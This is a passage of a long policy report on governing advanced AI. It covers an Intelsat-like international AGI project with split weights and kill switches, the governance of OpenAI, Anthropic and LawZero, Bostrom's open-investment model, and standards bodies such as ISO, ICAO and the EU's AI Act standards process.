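|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders' and the reserved 10% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' and the 23% for sale, if countries buy all of it | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

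Since 52 is two thirds of 78, the United States passes the test alone whenever the voting shares add up to 78 or less. This would certainly be the case at the beginning, before the project sold any shares, and it could remain so for years if companies bought most of them. MacAskill does not make clear whether the reserved shares carry votes. Most of them probably would not, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board.

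The founders' test is much stronger. It requires six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision, and New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Germany's. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight. But those eight could never act without the United States, because together they would hold less than half of the votes.

The draft treaty omits the founders' test. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. If there are 78 or fewer voting shares, the United States could therefore rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight, since the proposal includes the test, but anyone who uses the draft should restore it. The treaty should also apply the test to any amendment that would remove it.

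### Split weights and shared off-switches

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, which might ignore the votes and seize the system once it worked. MacAskill proposes two technical protections.

The first is to encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that using them requires the agreement of two thirds. Shamir's secret sharing is a standard way to do something like this. The project locks the weights with a secret number *k*, the key, and picks five other numbers at random to make the formula

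P(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Each of the nine founders receives the value of P at a different point, from P(1) to P(9), and the project destroys the original key. Any six values determine the formula and therefore *k*. If the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock's does at twelve, five values reveal nothing about the key.

This would protect a stored copy of the weights well. But a data centre has to unlock the weights to train or run the model, and a government that controls the building and the company inside it could try to copy them then. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it, which would make copying harder, but they are less reliable against an attacker who has physical access to them and plenty of time. The American companies that developed the model would also know how to train another one.

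MacAskill's other protection is a set of kill switches that would let each founding member's leaders shut down the data centres. A host that planned to break the agreement would first try to disconnect the switches on its own territory. Chips that stop working unless the other founders regularly renew their permission would be harder to evade, but they would let any one of nine governments, or a hacker who obtained its codes, stop the project. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce false alarms but make it harder to shut the project down in a real emergency. The United States might accept a weaker version, in which each founder owned some of the chips and could destroy only those, but it would then keep its own chips even if the others destroyed theirs.

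I would not expect either protection to hold for long against a determined host.

They would mainly give the allies a warning, which is useful only while the allies can still respond, for example by refusing to supply chips or chipmaking machines. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether members could enforce any commitment once one of them had a decisive advantage.

### Whether the comparison holds

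Communications satellites had military uses, but armed forces could build separate, classified systems and leave Intelsat to carry civilian traffic. Separating military from civilian uses would be much harder with AGI, because a system that can design software or plan logistics for a company can do the same for an army. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that military value makes an agreement more difficult. They suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving full access to the technology only to a few founders. They also hope that AI might help members check that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes. Limiting membership reduces mistrust, but the founders would still have to agree on what their own armed forces could do with the system.

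Private companies have a stronger position in AI than they had in satellites. AT&T was a leader in satellite research, but the American government had developed much of the technology and controlled every American launcher. The White House's *Johnson Directive* (1965) made a single global system official policy and allowed the government to withhold space technology from other countries. AI companies own nearly all the advanced chips and don't depend on the government for anything like a launcher. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved as AI needs more money and energy and matters more to national security, though they don't know how soon. MacAskill's plan to hire the companies avoids having to replace them, but a project that depends on one contractor may struggle to overrule it.

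Intelsat could share inventions freely because its agreement did not cover launchers, the most dangerous technology. In AI, the methods and weights that members would most want to share are also the ones most worth stealing. MacAskill concedes that more participants could make security harder. Splitting the weights would let members share control without each holding a usable copy, but it would not protect training methods that engineers can remember. If allies received neither the weights nor the methods, they would get less from joining than Intelsat's members did.

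Both plans leave most of the world out at the start. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the 1964 Intelsat negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. But any member of the International Telecommunication Union, which included nearly every UN member, could apply to join. China joined in 1977, the year after Taiwan's government withdrew. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AGI project in China could be dangerous to everyone, so China's absence would matter far more than the Soviet Union's did.

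MacAskill calls his group of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control. He would invite China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make that easier. Taiwan, which makes almost all leading AI chips, could still buy shares but would have no founder's veto. Other countries would get a share of the profits. If 190 countries were in good standing, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.08% of the profits. From a profit of $1 trillion, that would be $760 million, compared with $520 billion for the United States.

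The later loss of American control may be the hardest part of Intelsat to repeat. The United States accepted it because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that an American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence. But allies have more leverage than in the 1960s, since the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for chips. That leverage would weaken if the United States built its own supply chain or already had enough chips to develop AGI.

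MacAskill's draft provides for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. By then the United States might have little reason to negotiate. Intelsat's 1964 treaty set a target of January 1970 for its replacement but kept the interim rules in force until the new ones were ready, so the three-year delay prolonged American control. A treaty for AGI could give the United States a reason to agree on time by automatically lowering its vote, for instance to Intelsat's later limit of 40%, if the members missed the deadline.

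## Choosing who owns the developer: non-profits, public benefit companies and open shareholding

If states don't own the developer of the most powerful AI, public control depends largely on company and charity law. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, and both then needed far more money than donors could give. Their histories are the best evidence of how well a legal structure protects such a promise.

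### Ways to bind a developer to a purpose

| Means | Who can enforce it | Cost in capital |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has no owners | The state attorney general | It can't sell shares, so it relies on donations, grants and loans |
| An outside body appoints the directors | That body | Apparently small, judging by Anthropic's share sale |
| Investors' returns have a ceiling | The charity that would receive the excess | Investors may pay less, or press to remove the ceiling |
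| The company's charter states a public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Probably small, since directors still weigh profit |

A non-profit must use its assets for its charitable purpose. In the United States, a state's attorney general can sue it if its directors do otherwise. Members of the public usually can't sue, and donors find it difficult. Attorneys general have many charities to watch, so they tend to look closely only when a charity wants to sell or restructure something large.

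A public benefit corporation has shareholders and can pay dividends. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

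Anthropic's purpose therefore became much easier to enforce when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, 2% of the company would cost $22 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. But only investors can sue under this rule, so it doesn't help other people harmed by a model. Courts are also reluctant to overrule directors who considered a decision properly and had nothing personal to gain from it.

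### OpenAI's move from charity to company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. It received about $130 million in donations, far too little for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investment while the non-profit stayed in control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that.

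In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with another developer and start helping it if that developer came close to building AGI first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This promise would do more to end a race than anything in the later White House accord, but no outsider can enforce it. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites two sources who told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying in October 2026 to sign up investors before Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models. None of this breaks the promise, because OpenAI has never had to accept that Anthropic meets the conditions.

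### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

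This is only partly a case of profit defeating safety, though people often cite it as one. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The case is better evidence of the limits of a board's legal power. The directors had every legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not keep the company running without its staff and its supplier of computing power. A charity that might need to dismiss its chief executive should have a successor ready, an explanation it can publish, and computing power that doesn't come from an investor.

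### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the non-profit in control. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still in control and Microsoft holding about 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation received about 26% and will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

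The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted several conditions. Delaware's include these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
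- The committee's chair can observe the company's board but can't be a member of it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which would let directors weigh danger against profit, and a public official backs it. But two directors are very few, and because the two boards shared almost all their members in October 2025, the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

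The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its holding fell from 26% to about 22%, worth some $190 billion. A safety decision that reduced the company's value by a tenth would then cost the charity about $19 billion that it could have given away, so its directors could honestly believe that protecting the share price serves the mission.

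Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before a trial, and it went ahead that October. The attorneys general had more influence on the terms, because OpenAI needed them not to object.

OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company submitted a confidential draft registration in June 2026 but had not decided on timing. Its president, Greg Brockman, believes it will be ready in 2027. SmartAsset cites a projection that between 2026 and 2030 OpenAI will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in, so it will need other funding. While the draft stays confidential, outsiders can't check whether new shareholders would gain any power over the Foundation's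 appointments.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was founded as a company in 2021, so it had no charity to convert. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose part of its board. Its share sale added a second source of control, a special share for its seven founders.

| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
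| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general votes decide shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The founders own about 10% of the company but win any general vote on which they agree. Each founder has one vote on how to use the F share. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the A shareholders, according to the anonymous newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

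The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They can't set strategy. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

Others can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees together can now overrule it. This guards against trustees who behave foolishly, but it leaves the trust weakest against the people most likely to disagree with it. Founders and employees own much of the stock, and at OpenAI in 2023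 the staff's threat to leave defeated the board.

The trust has used its power of appointment cautiously. In October 2026 its appointees on Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, is joining the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Experienced outsiders may be willing to refuse a chief executive, but they will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

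A vacancy on the board is more worrying. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had therefore lost its majority for at least four months without anyone having to override it.

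At the time, the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust had promised to appoint particular people. loops called on Anthropic to publish both. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, a seat on that committee.

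### What the trust cost in capital

Anthropic's share sale suggests that a company can greatly limit its shareholders' power and still raise money. It priced its shares above its announced range and raised a record $81.3 billion from the public. Technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares. The price rose 17% on the first day. Investors might have paid more for a company without a trust, but any discount was too small to prevent a record sale.

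Investors may accept that safety could cost them money, as the prospectus warns, or they may not expect the trust ever to cost them much. The share price is consistent with both explanations, but only the first would be good news for the public purpose.

Anthropic's spending plans give investors some reason to doubt that it would stop. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could afford to delay a model for months. A pause of several years would be much harder, because the payments would still come due and the trust can't cancel them.

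### A laboratory that lives on donations

Yoshua Bengio, who proposed the network of public-interest laboratories, founded a non-profit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its researchers are working on what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it to check their AI agents' actions in advance and block dangerous ones.

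LawZero has no shareholders who could press it to release a product, but without them it has raised far less money. It started with about $30 million from donors, while Anthropic's share sale and the accompanying purchases by technology companies raised $107.3 billion, more than 3,500 times as much. At the price that Juijn and colleagues assumed, LawZero's first donations would buy about 400 superchips and leave nothing for salaries, whereas the Centre for Future Generations wanted 200,000 superchips. LawZero can therefore keep its purpose fairly easily, but it is unlikely to train a leading model and has no power over the developers that do. Its donors could still change its direction by withdrawing, which is harder to see than a shareholder vote.

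### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, takes nearly the opposite approach. He would leave AGI to one or more companies but encourage people, funds and governments around the world to buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe product. He thinks this is more realistic than a new international body because it relies on property law that already works. He also thinks today's arrangements are close to it.

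Bostrom suggests several classes of shares. In his example, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI could buy the others, and key parties could receive Class C shares as founders' shares. No country could own more than about 20%. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration, but with them a company could have many owners and still be controlled by one. If it has 999 Class A shares and one Class C share, the owner of the Class C share wins every vote.

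The plan also needs protection against expropriation, in which a government takes the company or most of its profits. Bostrom wants the American government to promise, if possible in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would spread its data centres across several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. Powerful people at home and abroad would own shares and so have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights.

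Anthropic now resembles Bostrom's example in some ways, since it is a public benefit corporation with several share classes and anyone with access to the market can buy in. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors. The full 20% would be about 196 million shares, or 1.5% of the company, and would give their holders roughly 1% of the general votes and no say over the trust's four directors.

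### The inequality comparison

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It uses the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of the total the poorest part of the population owns. If B is the area under that curve,

G = 1 − 2B.

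Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they all owned equal parts of a nationalised project and nobody else owned anything, the curve would stay at zero for 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. B would be a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, giving a Gini coefficient of 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96. He puts the coefficient for world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and concludes that open investment is less unequal.

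The figure for stocks is a guess. Bostrom starts from a measured coefficient of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it a little because stocks are more concentrated. In the United States, for instance, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of wealth. But many people own no shares at all, even through a pension. If a fraction *z* of people own none and the coefficient among the owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is

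G = z + (1 − z)g.

If 80% of people owned no shares and the coefficient among the rest were 0.8, the overall coefficient would be 0.96, and the advantage Bostrom describes would disappear. These figures are invented but not extreme.

The measure is even less suitable for comparing power. If one president controlled the nationalised project alone, the coefficient would rise from 0.96 to almost exactly 1. That increase of 0.04 is no bigger than the gap between nationalisation and open investment, though most people would care far more about the change from equal control by all Americans to control by a dictator.

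Votes can also be much more concentrated than profits. At Anthropic, seven founders cast 50.1% of the general votes. Suppose the other 49.9% were spread as evenly as Bostrom thinks world stock ownership is. The area under the curve would shrink to 49.9% of its former size, and the coefficient for votes would be

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.96.

Starting from 0.90 gives 0.95, so by Bostrom's own measure voting power in a company like Anthropic would be about as unequal as in his nationalised project. His argument is stronger for profits. If the founders receive 10% of the profits and the rest is distributed in line with world stock ownership, the coefficient is between 0.91 and 0.93. He adds that governments would tax the profits and spend some of the revenue on people who own no shares, although an American government project could also share its profits abroad.

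### Objections to open investment

Critics object that the plan would reward founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous by speeding up AI. Bostrom replies that these people followed the existing rules, that confiscating their gains afterwards would set a bad precedent, and that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily. This reply addresses the rewards for past investment better than the incentives for future investment, since the prospect of a huge gain would still encourage people to take risks now.

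Others doubt that any government can bind itself not to seize a company that has become essential to national security. Bostrom points to the strong demand for American bonds as a sign that investors trust American promises. But repaying debt is routine, while leaving AGI in private hands could mean giving up military power. Bostrom accepts that AGI companies may be more tempting to seize than weapons manufacturers, partly because they would employ few people and might be blamed for lost jobs.

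Owning shares would give foreign investors little protection against being denied the technology. The United States could respect a Chinese fund's shares and still forbid the company to sell China its best systems. Bostrom admits that rivals would probably keep their own AGI projects, though perhaps with less urgency. He notes that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its purpose. Under Delaware law, they would first have to own enough shares, and they would be asking an American court to overrule an American company on a question of national security.

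If millions of investors and many politicians own shares in AGI companies, they will resist expropriation, which is the plan's main strength, but they will also have a reason to resist a pause or a strict safety rule. Bostrom expects the host government to keep its power to impose either, but wide ownership would make that power harder to use, so the safety rules would have to be in place before the shares are sold.

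### Whether a purpose still binds

There is no well-documented case so far of a charity, trust or public benefit duty stopping a leading AI developer from doing something profitable. OpenAI's board came closest in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but it was not trying to block a product, and he was reinstated within a week. Trustees may have intervened privately. Managers have also chosen to delay products over safety, but this doesn't show that an ownership structure would restrain managers who wanted to go ahead, which is when it matters most.

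A purpose can weaken without a formal change to the charter. Signs of this include overseers' seats staying empty, the same people filling both boards, and a company removing a limit before it has ever cost investors anything, as OpenAI did with its ceiling on returns. Promises can also become conditional on what competitors do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. That may be reasonable, since one company's pause might let a rival take the lead, but it makes the trust unlikely to produce a pause by itself.

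To get better evidence from the start, founders of a new developer could require its overseers to publish each year which major decisions they reviewed and which they opposed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The founders could also give the overseers their own technical staff and a budget that managers can't cut, and let a public official fill any seat that stays vacant for more than sixty days.

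## Writing common standards and getting them adopted

Unlike a purpose in one company's charter, a common standard can apply to every developer, but only if developers have a reason to follow it. People who design AI institutions usually look to three rule-making bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). These bodies write their rules in different ways, and people follow those rules for different reasons.

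### Votes, rough consensus and treaties

ISO is a private organisation whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. It writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A single rulebook is due to replace the two organisations' separate ones on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

Under that rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026), a new project needs the support of two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them must supply experts. The experts write a draft, and the committee comments on it until the chair judges that there is consensus, meaning that no important group still opposes the draft on a substantial issue. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. All the national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote, and if the draft needs technical changes after that, they vote again.

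A draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes are against, including votes from national bodies outside the committee.

Suppose 21 participating members vote for a draft, 9 vote against, and nobody else votes. Its 70% support meets the two-thirds condition, but it fails because 30% of votes against is too many.

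| Votes | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 for, 9 against | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| The same, and 6 outside bodies vote for | 70% | 25% | Passes |
| 21 for, 9 against, but 2 of the 9 give no technical reason | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 19 for, 11 against, and 20 outside bodies vote for | 63% | 22% | Fails |

The draft in the third row passes because ISO and IEC ignore negative votes submitted without technical comments, as well as abstentions. The one-quarter limit on negative votes lets a fairly small minority stop a draft, while the two-thirds condition prevents countries that took no part in the work from outvoting those that did.

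ISO can't make anyone follow a standard, but buyers such as manufacturers can, by refusing to deal with suppliers that lack a certificate from a private auditor. Trade law adds some pressure, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. Engineers take part as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and they don't vote formally. The chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus", which depends more on whether the group has answered an objection than on how many people share it. Groups sometimes hum to show which option they prefer, which avoids counting hands. Before a specification can become a full Internet Standard, at least two independent implementations of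 it must work together.

A company that ignores an IETF standard may find that its equipment can't connect to anyone else's. The pressure to adopt a new standard disappears if the old one still works. In the 1990s the IETF published a new addressing system, IPv6, because the internet was running out of addresses. Three decades later, a lot of traffic still uses the old system because engineers found ways to keep it going.

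ICAO's authority comes from a treaty that 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944. ICAO sets minimum standards with help from industry experts, and a state that can't meet one is supposed to report how its rules differ. ICAO also audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports, and publishes the results.

ICAO cannot stop a flight, but its members can, as Trager, Harack and colleagues explain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

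### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to govern civilian AI in a similar way. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which the plan would regulate. It has six steps:

1. States with leading AI companies set up national regulators and help other states do the same.
2. Governments agree on minimum standards and found an International AI Organization (IAIO).
3. Each state writes the standards into its own law. One possible version requires licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train with large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers.
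4. The IAIO checks whether each state has passed these laws and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
5. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They also stop exporting advanced chips to those states.
6. After some notice, a state has to adopt these trade bans itself to keep its certificate.

The compute threshold is the same as MAGIC's, but developers with a licence could exceed it.

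The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a state that breaks the rules also harms the state that does it, so each government prefers to leave it to the others. A state whose own certificate depends on enforcing the bans risks its trade by doing nothing. The same link could make the system fragile. If the United States or the EU left, other states would have to choose between their certificates and a huge market, and many might leave too. Trager and colleagues accept that the strict version could collapse if a few key markets left.

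The IAIO would certify states rather than developers, mainly to protect the developers' secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to copy its methods. Instead, the national regulator would examine the developer, and the IAIO would examine the regulator. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect their companies.

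This protection is incomplete, because writing the standards can also require secret knowledge. If a company discovers an algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient, the threshold should fall, but the company and its government may want to keep the discovery secret. Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator could estimate efficiency from a model's compute and test scores without seeing the algorithm. Even then, a rival state would learn from the estimate that a better method exists.

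AI also differs politically from aviation. The great powers all want planes to arrive safely, and none gains much from another's accidents. In AI, they compete over the technology itself and may use the monitoring body to spy. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN or be an independent non-profit.

### Whether the pressure changes what states do

The plan combines features of ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It borrows ICAO's public audits of states and threat of lost market access, and FATF's practice of checking results as well as laws. FATF has 40 recommendations, but it also assesses whether a country achieves eleven practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks may then apply extra checks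 to transactions involving those countries.

Many countries changed their laws to meet FATF's recommendations. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But they add that money laundering is hard to measure, so the figures don't show whether it has fallen. An AI regime could have the same problem if a state passed every required law but gave its regulator too few staff to change what developers do.

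Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although far more people were flying by then. Safety did improve, but this is poor evidence of ICAO's effect, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over those 75 years and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. Trager and colleagues credit much of the improvement to national regulators, airlines and airports working together.

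Kyrgyzstan is a more informative case because an audit there led to a specific fix. After ICAO audited the country in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and other countries donated courses. Kyrgyzstan then resolved a significant safety concern. This is only one case, and the help may have mattered more than the pressure.

A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. The ozone treaty fits this pattern. However, states may choose to attach trade penalties to treaties they already intend to keep, so the penalties may not explain the success.

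Even if the pressure works, it works mainly on small countries. The United States loses almost nothing by excluding Kyrgyz airlines, but hardly any country could exclude American ones without serious harm to itself. A certification system for AI would therefore be weakest against the United States and China, whose developers matter most, unless each was willing to use it against the other. It would be more useful for stopping developers from moving to countries with no rules.

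### AI standards in 2026

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how managers review the results. An auditor can certify a company under it without measuring what any of its models can do.

The EU needed more specific standards for its AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which are written by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows a harmonised standard approved by the European Commission is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

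The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still sell a hiring system that discriminates.

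The Commission asked for European standards in May 2023, and the work fell well behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed late drafts to skip the formal vote if they had already passed the public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group to finish. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

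The first of these standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission has approved it and it applies from 14 October 2026. Standards on other subjects, such as cybersecurity and logging, are supposed to follow.

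By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for high-risk systems due in August 2026 will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for the change. A legislature that relies on a standards committee should therefore set a fallback for late delivery, such as temporary rules written by the regulator. Otherwise, companies that dislike a law can benefit when the committee is slow. The EU's Act does allow the Commission to write its own specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so.

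The leading developers also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities and managing the risks, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Its work deals much more directly with the dangers of frontier AI than ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 does. But the members are writing guidance for themselves, and the Forum cannot stop any of them from releasing a model.

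ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover how a company works, while the Forum advises companies on how to test their models. None of them sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### Who sits on the committees

Microsoft describes industry standards as the first of three layers of AI governance, with national regulation and international agreements building on them. If so, whoever writes the standards also influences the other two layers. Writing standards also involves more than technical decisions. The European Ombudsman's notice *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that CEN and CENELEC have to make broad choices about protecting fundamental rights. For example, someone has to decide how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable in a hiring system.

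The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominate this work. The Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to play a central part because the task requires technical expertise and they are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on the AI committee.

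The survey doesn't settle the matter, because "independents" could include consultants with clients in the industry, and a count of experts is little evidence of who has time to write the drafts. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's list of members shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in an April 2026 letter that important questions about transparency were still open (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

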